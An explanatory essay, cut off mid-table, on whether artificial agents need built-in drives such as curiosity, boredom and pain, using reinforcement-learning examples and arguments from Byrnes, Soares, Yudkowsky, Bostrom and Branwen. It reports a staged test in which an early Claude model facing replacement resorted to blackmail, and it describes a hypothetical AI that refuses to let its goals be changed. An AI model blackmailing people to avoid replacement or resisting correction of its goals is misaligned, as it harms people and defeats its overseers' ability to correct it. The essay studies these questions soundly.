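# Whether an artificial mind needs curiosity, boredom, pleasure and pain

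## What a motivational system is and what is in dispute

The motivational system of an animal or a machine is the set of parts that determine what it pursues, what it avoids and how hard it tries. Hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, curiosity and boredom determine much of this in people and other animals. Designers of artificial agents (programs or robots that choose actions to achieve a goal) need something to replace these, and they disagree about what. Some think a machine needs built-in curiosity, present before it has learned anything, to learn about the world. Others think curiosity is only how evolution got animals to investigate, and that a machine can investigate just as well because it has worked out that investigating is useful. There are similar disagreements about boredom, pleasure and pain.

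Most of the dispute uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward, without being told which actions are right. One example is a household robot whose owners want it to fetch things, but which starts with no information about where they keep anything.

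### How reward shapes what the robot does

Suppose the designers give the robot 1 point whenever it hands over the object somebody asked for, and 0 at every other moment. This rule is its reward function, which turns what happens to the robot into a number that the robot learns to increase. Researchers call this reward sparse because the robot earns the point only after a long series of correct moves: crossing the hall, entering the kitchen, opening the correct cupboard, gripping a mug and carrying it back. The rule doesn't specify any of these steps, so the robot's first success may well be luck.

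Learning then has to spread that one point backwards over the moves that led to it. The usual device is a value function, the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. In its simplest form this is a table with one number for each situation. Let every number start at 0, except that a completed delivery has the fixed value 1. After each move, the robot shifts the number for the situation it has just left part of the way towards the number for the situation it has reached:

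V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the old situation, V(s′) is the value of the new one, and α is the fraction of the gap between them that the robot closes each time. Sutton and Barto use this rule to show how a program can learn noughts and crosses, where winning the game takes the place of delivering the mug.

In a shortened version of the errand, α is one half and there are three situations: the hall, the kitchen and the open left-hand cupboard. The first successful errand raises only the cupboard's value, from 0 to 0.5, because only the cupboard comes directly before the delivery. The second raises the kitchen's value to 0.25, halfway to the cupboard's 0.5, and the cupboard's to 0.75. After the third, the hall has a value of 0.125, the kitchen 0.5 and the cupboard 0.875. When somebody next asks for a mug, the robot compares the situations it could move to and usually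 picks the one with the highest value. It heads for the kitchen, although it has never received a point for being there.

Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a rise in predicted reward can act as a reward, so an agent can learn before it finishes a task. Psychologists call the same effect in animals secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that has repeatedly come before food becomes rewarding too.

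Delivering the mug is an end for this robot, pursued for its own sake, while the kitchen and the cupboard are means, pursued only because they lead to a delivery. If the family moves the mugs to a shelf, the cupboard's value falls over the next few errands and the robot stops going there. The point it gets for a delivery stays the same, because learning changes the value function but not the reward function. The robot consults its values when it chooses, however, so most of what an onlooker sees it seeking will be means. Somebody who watches a robot open one drawer after another cannot tell from that alone whether opening drawers is an end for it or a means.

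### Drives, and reward that comes from within

The designers could also add 0.1 of a point to the robot's reward each time its camera captures the inside of a drawer or cupboard for the first time. The robot would then have a drive, a built-in part that makes some things rewarding or aversive in themselves, before any learning. Steven Byrnes (2026) uses the word in nearly this way in *Two subsystems*, part of a series on the safety of AI that works like a brain, where he treats the components of the reward function as innate drives. He distinguishes them from explicit goals such as getting out of debt, which form only when drives combine with a great deal of learned knowledge. He also suggests, while warning that he is oversimplifying, that similar learning machinery produces different behaviour in humans and squirrels because the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel brainstem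 rewards burying nuts.

The 0.1 for a new drawer is an intrinsic reward because the robot computes it from its own knowledge, in this case from what it has already seen. A penalty for a low battery would also be intrinsic, since it depends on the robot's own condition. The point for a delivery is an extrinsic reward, given for success at the task the designers set. Barto warns against taking the two words to mean inside and outside the body. In an animal, the machinery that produces reward signals is part of the nervous system, and in a robot it can sit in the casing with everything else. In the theory, the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, and the rest of the robot is part of that component's environment.

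Barto doubts that a clear line exists. He places rewards on a continuum, from those linked directly to evolutionary success, such as eating, to those whose link is indirect and uncertain, such as play. A robot has a designer with a stated task, so the line is easier to draw for a robot than for a rat.

The idea that curiosity is a drive comes from experiments on animals, particularly rats. Barto recounts findings that hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. One explanation is that animals learn to like exploring because it once led to food. Most psychologists abandoned this explanation because children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn such a connection. Exploring also stays rewarding without further pairing with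 food, whereas a learned reward fades unless the pairing continues. The evidence that curiosity is a drive in animals is therefore fairly good, but it does not settle whether a machine needs such a drive.

Any agent that learns by trial and error must balance exploitation, which is using the best option it knows, against exploration, which is trying options that might be better. Curiosity helps animals solve this problem. Suppose a robot has found scissors in a study at the far end of the house but has never opened one of the kitchen drawers. It can exploit what it knows by going to the study, or explore by opening the drawer, which may waste a minute or shorten every later trip for scissors. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that only exploits or only explores will fail at its task, and that mathematicians have studied the right balance for decades without resolving it.

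Designers can get the robot to open the drawer in several ways. They can have it make a random move now and then. They can reward it for novelty or surprise. Or they can have it estimate how much better its errands would go if it knew what was in the drawer, which decision theorists call the value of information. All of these methods can produce the same arm movement.

### Three things that go by the name of curiosity

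Nate Soares (2023) argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that much of the debate about curious machines goes wrong because people confuse three meanings of "curiosity". It can mean a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world: noticing a surprise, attending to it, and staying with it until an explanation turns up. It can mean the drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in us. Or it can mean something people value for its own sake as part of a good life, which Soares classes as "Fun".

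Soares argues that a machine will probably need the behaviours to achieve anything difficult, but it does not follow that it must have the drive behind them, and still less that it will care about discovery as people do. He makes the same argument about survival, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A household robot could avoid falling down the stairs because it fears heights, or because it calculates that it can't deliver mugs if it is smashed. Soares claims only that drives are one way among others to get the behaviour, not that machines will lack them.

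The difference between having a drive and valuing its object is hard to keep in mind, because a drive by definition makes something rewarding in itself. Someone with a strong taste for sugar may wish to be rid of it, yet be glad to be curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) treat the endorsement of a drive as separate mental machinery from the drive itself. It takes still more machinery for people to see a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container and warm to it as a fellow investigator. The 0.1 of a point would send the household robot to new drawers without any of this machinery, even if nothing in the robot approved of being curious.

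Boredom divides in the same way. When the robot has looked into the same empty drawer ten times, the useful behaviour is to look somewhere else. A drive could produce this behaviour, for instance a penalty that grows with each look that turns up nothing new. Human boredom may be a similar drive. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is an adaptive signal for managing the balance between exploration and exploitation, and that actions which yield no information may have become unpleasant for that reason. People also value variety itself. Most of us would think a life of one endlessly repeated day a poor one, even if a drug kept the boredom away.

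The behaviour associated with pain is pulling back from damage and not repeating whatever caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that this began as a simple reflex connecting a sensor directly to a limb, and that evolution later added a central "Don't Do That Again" signal that many sensors could trigger. A designer could copy this by connecting a heat sensor in a robot's gripper to a negative reward. The robot might also avoid a hot stove without this signal, by calculating that a melted gripper could not hold a mug. Neither design includes the human attitude of regarding pain as bad in itself and minding it in others.

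### Function and feeling

Whether a drive comes with a feeling is a separate question from what the drive does. Everyday words make the two hard to separate, since "pain" means both the signal that makes us pull a hand away and the way it hurts. Sutton and Barto say that in a biological system we might think of rewards as analogous to pleasure and pain, but their theory requires only that a reward be a number. Barto notes that the theory doesn't mention feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness. He grants that this may leave out something important, but holds that a framework built on maximising a quantity does not depend on such feelings. If the heat sensor sends −1, the robot's values change and it keeps away from the stove, but we could know every step of that process and still not know whether the robot felt pain.

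The same gap appears in far more complicated systems. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. To find out whether the patterns had any effect, they artificially strengthened some of them. In one staged test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had come across material for blackmail. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it.

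These patterns are not drives in the sense defined above, because the model learned them largely from predicting human writing and not from a reward function. They do show an emotion-like state measurably affecting what a machine does. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" and adds that none of this establishes whether language models feel anything.

### The positions, and where they part

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a sufficiently capable mind can do the useful work of curiosity, boredom, pleasure and pain by calculation, without a drive for any of them. Byrnes holds that a learner that starts knowing nothing needs a curiosity drive early in training, though its designers can probably switch the drive off later. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that reward for the task is enough, because an agent will learn to explore exactly where exploring raises its reward. A fourth view,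 with roots in the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that all behaviour goes back to bodily needs, is that a mind must have something like pleasure and pain, tied to a condition of its own that it has to maintain.

These positions make different predictions about what the household robot will do if its only reward is the point for a delivery. It might find the mugs anyway, or it might wander about the hall until someone gives it a reward for looking. Researchers can partly test this by training the same learner with and without a curiosity reward. A related question is whether the robot needs some counterpart of boredom to get away from the empty drawer, or whether keeping count of what each look has yielded would be enough.

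The other two disagreements are about what a drive leads to once an agent has it. One is whether a very capable machine rewarded only for new sights, and not for deliveries, would take an interest in human beings and so keep them around. Some people expect it would, but Soares thinks they are mistaken. The other is whose aims a drive serves when it sits alongside the designer's task. At the rates given above, the robot gets as much reward from opening ten new drawers as from delivering one mug, so it may open drawers while its owner waits for the mug.

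## The view that calculation can replace drives

Soares holds that a machine can do without a curiosity drive. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, he and Yudkowsky propose that it can instead calculate what it would gain by finding something out, and investigate when the gain is large enough. They think that people who expect a machine to be curious usually overlook this option and assume that it either delights in discovery or never investigates anything. If those were the only options, a machine without the delight would do well to add it.

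### What information is worth

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the standard definition of the value of information. It is the expected value of the agent's best decisions with the information, minus the expected value of its best decisions without it.

Suppose an agent has two levers and n pulls left. Lever A always gives a reward of 5. Lever B gives either 9 every time (probability 0.3) or 0 every time (probability 0.7), so one pull of B is enough to find out which.

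An agent that thinks only about its next pull will never touch B, which pays 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 on average against a certain 5. An agent that plans ahead will reason differently. If it tries B and B is good, it stays with B and collects 9n. If B is dead, it gets nothing for that pull and 5 for each of the other n − 1. On average, trying B once and then using the better lever yields

0.3 × 9n + 0.7 × 5(n − 1) = 6.2n − 3.5

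whereas staying with A yields 5n. With two pulls left, trying B is worth 8.9 and staying with A is worth 10, so the agent leaves B alone. With three pulls left the figures are 15.1 and 15, and B is just worth a try. With a hundred they are 616.5 and 500.

The trial lowers the agent's expected reward on that pull by 2.3, the difference between 5 and 2.7. But there is a 0.3 chance that the agent will then collect 9 instead of 5 on every later pull, an average gain of 1.2 per pull. Two later pulls add 2.4, slightly more than the trial loses, so the agent starts to explore when three pulls remain.

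This agent gets no reward for knowing what B does. If B could yield at most 4, the agent would never try it, however many pulls it had, because no result could make it switch from lever A. An agent with a curiosity drive, in the form of a bonus of 4 for pulling any untried lever, would pull B with only one pull left, and would also pull it if B could yield no more than 4.

Bostrom also concludes from the definition that information that will never affect a decision has no value. In the formal model, information can't have negative value either, though he warns that the model leaves out agents who value knowledge for its own sake and situations in which others can see into the agent's mind. If knowledge takes resources to acquire or keep, an agent that wants it only as a means may prefer to have less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches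 itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

### Knowledge that pays off unforeseeably

The lever example gives the agent the odds, which most real situations don't. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this difficulty themselves in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, with the example of someone who notices an odd-looking patch of earth, has no reason to think it matters, digs anyway out of curiosity, and finds buried treasure. It is hard to see what numbers a calculating agent could have used to decide whether to dig.

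Their answer starts from the fact that people aren't equally curious about everything. A strange squawk from the bathroom gets our full attention, a discoloured patch of ground gets a little, and the sight of our own hands in the morning gets none. Evolution set these levels, because animals that investigated the right sorts of thing did better. The feeling that the patch might be worth digging therefore already contains an estimate based on past cases. A mind without the feeling could make the estimate explicitly. It could collect cases in which a discovery proved useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and learn which kinds of oddity tend to lead to such discoveries. It might then investigate every squawk, dig up patches of ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy as the results came in.

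Suppose the household robot has looked into 200 odd things. Looking into 196 of them gained it nothing, and looking into the other 4 saved it 50 minutes each. Each look has saved one minute on average, so the robot should look into the next odd thing whenever that takes less than a minute, even though it has no idea what it will find. The textbook calculation uses particular answers and adds up the benefit of knowing each, but an agent that has the general concept can also use a coarse estimate like this one.

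Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is a high standard to meet. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by an angry Thor. Students who learn the real explanation often find its mathematics boring, although the explanation is far more useful than the story. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution hasn't had time to adjust it to science.

This reply is strongest where odd things are common and investigating them usually brings a modest benefit. If one discovery in ten thousand is worth more than all the rest together, the robot will most likely miss it in 200 looks, and its average will be far too low. Natural selection acted on millions of cases, and drives let animals benefit from those cases without knowing about them. A machine trained on human writing can learn much of what those cases would teach it. A newly switched-on machine cannot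 calculate an average if it has no record of its own and no access to anyone else's.

### Why such a mind would refuse to become curious

A mind that can do without curiosity might still choose to acquire it. People enjoy being curious, and a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) would presumably understand how much they enjoy it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. Somebody offers to rebuild it to pursue happiness. The AI correctly predicts that its future self would be happy and would never want to go back, but would make fewer cubes because it would spend some of its resources on staying happy. The AI judges plans by the number of cubes, so it turns the offer down.

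They then ask the reader to imagine a similar offer from an alien, who has a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. Once you had taken it, you would beg not to be cured. Hardly anyone would take the pill for that reason, and the AI has no more reason to accept happiness.

On this view, calculation can also replace curiosity. An AI that accounts for the non-obvious value of information already investigates whatever is worth investigating. A taste for discovery would only add pursuits that aren't worthwhile, such as useless puzzle games. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this taste to a drug that makes you feel delighted whenever you open a car door. The drug wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries, and you might keep opening and closing the door instead of getting into the car.

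Bostrom argues that, in general, an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He also lists exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that they will trust it enough to trade. By the same logic, a cube-maker might accept some curiosity if its trading partners insisted on dealing with curious minds, but the titanium-cube story includes no such partners.

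A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the AI is already good at estimating what information is worth. If its estimates were slow or rough, it might get more cubes by giving itself a crude liking for novelty, much as a busy person relies on habits to avoid thinking every choice through. The AI has reason to refuse the drive only if its calculations work at least as well, which is the point in dispute.

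The argument also implies that any mind that already values curiosity would keep it. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake, for example, would expect to discover less without curiosity. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with calculation. The two claims are compatible because an AI can have a drive without endorsing it, and it could discard such a drive while keeping one it valued.

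### Branwen's argument from constraints

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in a comment on Soares's essay, says he thinks that reward for the task is enough. He makes the same argument on his website in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He starts with why curiosity benefits animals, and finds that an animal has to meet several conditions at once for it to do so.

The lever example shows why each condition matters. An agent must live long enough after a trial to recover the reward it gave up, which fits Branwen's observation that the young are much more curious than the old. It needs a memory, because an agent that forgets what B yielded has given up 2.3 for nothing. It must also be able to act on what it learns; Branwen says that plants are never curious and herbivores not very. The world has to vary enough that evolution can't build in the right answer, but not so much that discoveries soon become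 useless. If any of these conditions is missing, exploring brings no extra reward and a learning agent won't learn to explore. Curiosity in Branwen's sense is a behaviour that training produces when it increases reward, so designers need not build it in.

Many machines are free of these constraints. A kitten has to practise by pouncing on imaginary prey because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull, and its genes have no room for everything an adult cat has learned. The makers of a robot cat could copy a fully trained network into every new body and leave it to adapt to small differences in the legs, which Branwen expects to take seconds or minutes. If that were not enough, every robot cat could send its raw experience to all the others.

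Sharing results can also make exploring worthwhile. Suppose a hundred robots have two pulls each and share what they find. A robot on its own would pull A both times. But if one of the hundred tries B on its first pull while the rest pull A, all of them can make their second pull knowing which lever is better. Together they earn an average of 497.7 on the first round and 620 on the second, for a total of 1,117.7, compared with 1,000 if nobody tries B. The group can explore in this way even if the robot that tries B isn't curious about it.

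The robots need some way to decide which of them pulls B. Branwen suggests posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, in which each agent draws one guess about the world at random, with likelier guesses drawn more often, and then acts as if that guess were certain. About thirty of the hundred robots would be convinced that B is good, and the other seventy would be equally convinced that it is dead. He describes such agents as "zealous closed-minded fanatics", some of which succeed brilliantly while others are destroyed, and the rest learn from them in either case.

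Branwen calls this method optimal for a population, which is too strong. In the lever example, thirty robots make a trial that one could have made for all of them, and the average total drops to 1,051. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, found worse problems when they studied agents that share data while learning in the same environment. If each agent keeps its guess for a whole episode, it ignores what the others discover during that episode. If it draws a new guess at every step, it may head for one end of a corridor and then turn back because it now guesses that the reward is at the other end. A familiar alternative, in which every agent acts on the most optimistic view the evidence allows, can send them all to the same place.

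In their remedy, each agent draws a random number at the start and keeps it. A fixed rule then turns that number and the shared data into the agent's current guess, so the guess changes with new data but not erratically. In a follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), teams using this method on a pole-balancing task reached a high reward within 20 seconds of learning as the number of agents grew. Teams using the other methods improved much more slowly or not at all. Branwen is therefore right that a population can explore even if none of its members is curious, but it needs a good rule for dividing up the work.

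The approach also requires a group large enough to lose some of its members. A company with a thousand warehouse robots can lose a few fanatical ones, but a family with only one robot may not want to risk it falling down the stairs. Copying a skill saves the next machine from having to explore, but some agent had to acquire the skill first. Branwen proposes that machines could learn from the vast stock of video of people doing things, including foolish stunts. Much of that footage exists because people were curious, so a machine that learns from it still depends on human curiosity, although it needs none of its own.

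### Bayes-optimal exploration and its cost

The lever calculation is a small case of a general method called Bayes-optimal exploration. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, explain how it works. The agent assigns a probability to every way the world might be and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. It then treats its own beliefs as part of the situation it is in, and chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average over the time it has left:

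V(s, b, n) = max over actions of E[ r + V(s′, b′, n − 1) ]

Here s is the state of the world, b the agent's beliefs and n the number of steps left. E is the average over everything that might happen, r is the reward for the next step, and s′ and b′ are the state and beliefs that follow it. In the lever example, b is the chance that B is good, which starts at 0.3 and becomes 1 or 0 after one pull. The formula has no term for curiosity. A change in belief matters only for the reward it leads to later, so the agent gathers information exactly when doing so raises its expected reward.

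Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with an agent searching one region of a grid for a goal. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps the region systematically and remembers what it finds, so from its second attempt onwards it does as well as an agent that knew the location from the start. An agent using posterior sampling needs six attempts to do as well. It picks a possible location, walks straight there, then picks another, often crossing the same ground again.

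The problem is the amount of computation required. Suppose each lever pays or fails with a probability the agent doesn't know. Every pull then has four possible results, counting which lever the agent chose and whether it paid. Planning twenty pulls means considering 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for levers, where the agent only has to remember how often each one has paid and failed. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for a house full of cupboards, stairs and people, and Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact calculation hopelessly intractable for most interesting problems.

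An agent can approximate the Bayes-optimal choice instead of computing it exactly. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) present a program that samples one possible world from its current beliefs, simulates an episode in that world and records how each action turned out. It repeats this many times before each real move, and with unlimited repetitions it would reach the Bayes-optimal choice. They compared it with several rivals, including one that added a bonus for rarely visited situations, a simple counterpart of a curiosity drive. On an easy task with two loops, the two scored almost the same, 387.6 for the planner and 386 for the bonus method. On a harder maze, with at most 1.5 seconds of computation per move, the planner scored 965.2 and the bonus method 184.6.

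This is good evidence that even rough calculation can beat a drive. The planner could use information about how such mazes work, and Guez and colleagues remark that this kind of information is hard to express as a bonus. But the planner had that information only because it started with a description of the worlds it might be in and the probability of each.

A beginner has no such description, and the calculation is very sensitive to errors in one. Suppose the true chance that lever B is good is 0.3 but the agent believes it is 0.1. It will try B only if it has at least twelve pulls left. With ten left, it stays with A and earns 50, when trying B would have earned 58.5 on average. An agent that believed B had no chance of being good would never pull it, and so would never find out that it was wrong. A drive to try untested levers, whatever it believed, would make it pull B, which is one reason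 to think a learner needs to start out curious.

### Whether learned rules of thumb are enough

A defender of calculation can reply that an agent doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every decision, because training could give it rules of thumb that produce roughly the same choices. One way to do this is meta-learning, in which a network with a memory practises on thousands of related tasks and learns how to approach a new one. The network gets reward only for doing well. If exploring early in a task leads to more reward later, training will strengthen the habit of exploring early.

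The clearest success comes from Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained networks on games with two levers and twenty pulls, chosen because the Bayes-optimal strategy can be computed. The networks were rewarded only for their winnings, with no added reward for curiosity, yet they explored almost perfectly and earned virtually the same as the optimal player. The researchers could also translate the networks' internal states into the optimal player's tallies, and back again. This evidence is weaker than the match in behaviour, because on many tasks the states of untrained networks fitted about as well.

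Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested some of the conditions on Branwen's list in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained a language model to play a game with three levers, again without a reward for exploring. Their scale runs from 0 for random play to 1 for a player who knows the best lever. When the same levers stayed in place for 30 episodes on average, the model scored 0.704, against 0.614 for posterior sampling. When the levers changed after every episode, it scored 0.043. When it could remember only a few recent events, it scored −0.052. The same pattern appeared on a small grid with a goal to reach and holes to avoid.

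These falls in score don't show whether the model stopped exploring or explored and forgot, because a player with no memory can't use what it discovers. Its movements on the grid are better evidence. The model roamed widely in early episodes and later kept to the paths that led to the goal, though in some trials it kept walking into walls and never found the goal.

One of Rentschler and Roberts's results fits neither the calculating agent nor the curious one. They retrained the model to maximize only the reward in the current episode, which should have removed any reason to gather information for later. On the levers, it still explored about as well as before. They suspect that when the model has little evidence, its predictions of reward vary almost like random draws, so it does something close to posterior sampling by accident. On the grid, where a discovery takes longer to lead to reward,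 the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

A harder problem for the reply is that an agent has to explore to learn how to explore. Rentschler and Roberts avoided this by training their model on records of random moves, which is good enough when the grid is tiny. *MetaCURE* (2020) handles tasks with sparse rewards by giving the agent an intrinsic reward for experiences that help identify its current task. Early in training that reward acts much like curiosity, so in this case at least, something like curiosity helped the agent learn the rule of thumb that was supposed to make curiosity unnecessary.

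A learned rule can also turn out to be a drive. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) describes a search through many small programs for ones that help an agent learn. Each program computes an extra reward and adds it to the agent's own, so an agent with such a program is curious in the sense that matters here. The paper's hypothesis is that evolution found curiosity through a similar search, as a way to get animals to explore usefully early in life. If so, reward for the task may be enough to produce good exploration in the long run, but the resulting agent may still have a built-in preference for novelty.

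### What Soares and Yudkowsky leave open

None of this contradicts *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, which makes a narrower claim than its critics sometimes suppose. The paper allows that language models may come to value some useful strategies as ends in themselves, as humans did. An AI that was rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts about what is worth knowing. According to the paper, the first superintelligence probably won't resemble the cube-maker, and whatever leads AIs to investigate once they are smart enough will probably be neither human curiosity nor pure calculation. Rentschler and Roberts's model, which explored with no reason to, is a small example of what that could look like.

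They are most confident that an AI won't care about curiosity in the particular way humans do. They are less sure that a superintelligence will seek information purely as a means to other goals, though they think this is the most likely outcome. That prediction concerns a mind that already knows a great deal and can estimate what else is worth knowing. Another commenter on Soares's essay accepts that such a mind could use planning to produce curious behaviour, but asks how it would reach that point without a curiosity drive.

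## The view that a learner must start out curious

Byrnes thinks that a machine without a curiosity drive would never learn enough to plan its own investigations, but he agrees with Soares about minds that already know a lot. *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, gives the example of a machine that understands the world and itself and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It would look for new information and surprises because it had learned from experience that this is a good way to invent things. It probably wouldn't need a curiosity drive as well.

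A machine that is just starting out has not yet learned that surprises lead to something it wants, so it can't seek them as a means. Byrnes calls this a bootstrapping issue. He thinks designers need to build in a curiosity drive for early training and can probably turn it off later.

Byrnes bases this argument on his view that more than 90% of the human brain, by volume, learns from scratch. That part's first outputs are random and may only make the body twitch. They become useful because the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies rewards and corrections. Byrnes expects a machine with a similar learning system to need similar help. He adds that curiosity drives seem essential to good performance in machine learning. That doesn't prove that nothing else would work, and he puts a question mark beside curiosity in his own list of requirements for general intelligence.

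### Why luck is not enough

Suppose the household robot has to pass through 20 rooms to reach the mugs. Each room has two doors, one leading onwards and the other back to the start, and the only reward is the point for a delivery. Until the first delivery, every number in the robot's value table is 0, so it has no reason to prefer one door to the other and picks at random. It will choose correctly 20 times in a row about once in

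2²⁰ = 1,048,576

tries. At one door a second, the first delivery takes 24 days on average. With 40 rooms it would take almost 70,000 years. Persistence doesn't improve the odds, because a failed attempt leaves the value table exactly as it was.

If the robot also gets 0.1 of a point for each room it enters for the first time, the first correct door brings an immediate reward, so it can start learning long before it finds a mug. If it remembered every result and always headed for rooms it hadn't seen, it would make each mistake at most once. It would reach the mugs within 21 tries, and in 11 on average. Real learners are far slower, but they could take a thousand times as many tries and still need far fewer than a million.

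The benefit depends on the layout of the house, though. Curiosity helps most when mistakes lead back to familiar places and progress leads to new ones. Suppose instead that each wrong door led to another unfamiliar room with two more doors, and so on to a depth of 20. All 1,048,576 routes would then offer equal novelty, and only one would lead to the mugs. A robot that never repeated a route would still need about 524,000 tries on average, half as many as one that chose routes at random.

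Many video games work like this, which is one reason researchers test curiosity on them. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) focuses mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. A player must pick up a key, which earns points, to open a door to new rooms. An agent trained only to find new rooms will therefore earn some points on the way.

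The networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on two levers could learn to explore without a curiosity reward because, with so few options, random pulls produced some reward early on, and training could build on that. Byrnes's argument applies to tasks on which random behaviour produces no reward.

The argument also applies only to a learner that starts from nothing. Designers could put small extra rewards along the route to the mugs, though Burda and colleagues consider it impractical to do this by hand for every task. They could also train the robot on recordings of people, as Branwen suggests, so that it wouldn't have to find the kitchen by chance. Byrnes has shown that a beginner needs some guidance beyond the final reward, and a curiosity drive is one of several things that could provide it.

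### Cannell's stronger claim

Jacob Cannell, who runs a start-up and blogs about AI and neuroscience, goes further than Byrnes. In long comment-thread debates with Byrnes, he called curiosity and a related drive, empowerment, nearly unavoidable and almost a requirement for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with roughly the range of human abilities. Byrnes reviewed their differences in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*.

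Cannell's reason is that the world outside a video game doesn't display a score. Hunger, thirst and pain provide rewards and penalties, but an animal stops being hungry once it has eaten, and Cannell thinks such drives switch off too quickly to train a whole brain. Learning about the world and gaining influence over it can stay rewarding all day. They are also useful for almost any long-term goal, so one or two general drives could prepare an agent for goals it doesn't have yet.

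The point about hunger is a good one, because a baby that has just fed still has hours of learning ahead of it and needs something to keep it learning. But Soares also starts from the premise that knowledge is useful for almost any goal, and he concludes that a capable mind needs no built-in desire for knowledge. Cannell's argument therefore also needs Byrnes's premise that the learner can't yet work anything out for itself.

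Even then, "requirement" is too strong a word. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell allows that a machine could draw its first actions from human training data instead of acting at random. He also told Byrnes that any sensible design would use these drives to get a learner started, not as its final aim, so their views on that point are close.

### Turning curiosity into a number

To give an agent a curiosity drive, designers add a second term to its reward:

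r = e + βi

Here e is the extrinsic reward for the task, i is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight that the designers choose. In the household robot, e is 1 for a delivery, i is 1 for a new drawer and β is 0.1. Turning curiosity off, as Byrnes proposes, means reducing β to 0. The robot's learned values for unopened drawers would then fall, as the cupboard's value did when the family moved the mugs, unless the robot had already learned that opening drawers leads to deliveries. Byrnes doesn't say how designers would know when it had learned this.

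The simplest formula for i depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before:

i = b / √n(s)

The bonus for visiting situation s is b/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one, and b is the bonus for the first visit. With b set to 1, the first four visits bring 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5, and the hundredth brings 0.1. The typical error in an average also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as observations accumulate, so the bonus roughly follows how unsure the agent still is about the situation.

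Counting situations works when there are few of them. But a robot with a camera almost never receives the same picture twice, so nearly every count would stay at 1. One solution is to use pseudo-counts, where the agent estimates how common similar pictures have been and treats a near match as a partial repeat.

Another approach is to reward prediction error:

i = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

The robot is in situation s and is about to take action a, such as pulling a drawer handle. It predicts that its camera will show f(s, a) next, and the camera then shows s′. The bars stand for the size of the difference between the two. The robot receives the squared difference as reward and then uses the new picture to improve its predictions, so an ordinary drawer earns it less reward each time it is pulled.

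Rewards of this kind vary greatly between environments and shrink as the agent learns, which makes β hard to set. Burda and colleagues divide the reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's intrinsic returns vary. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against rescaling rewards using only the latest batch of experience. This turns tiny differences between nearly identical episodes into full-sized rewards, so the agent can keep collecting reward for novelty while seeing less and less of the world.

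Designers also have to decide whether a curious agent should count rewards it could earn after a game ends. Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who tries a risky move to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, the game ends and she has to replay the dull early part, but she can still find the room in a later game. An agent that expected no curiosity reward after "game over" would be too cautious to try, so the researchers count that reward across games. They count the game's points only within a single game, because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat this forever.

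### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose the house contains a washing machine whose display runs through a fixed sequence and a television that shows only static. The robot visits each four times and tries to predict what it will see. The table shows its errors and its learning progress, defined here as the fall in error since the previous visit.

| Visit | Error, washing machine | Error, static | Progress, washing machine | Progress, static |
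|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
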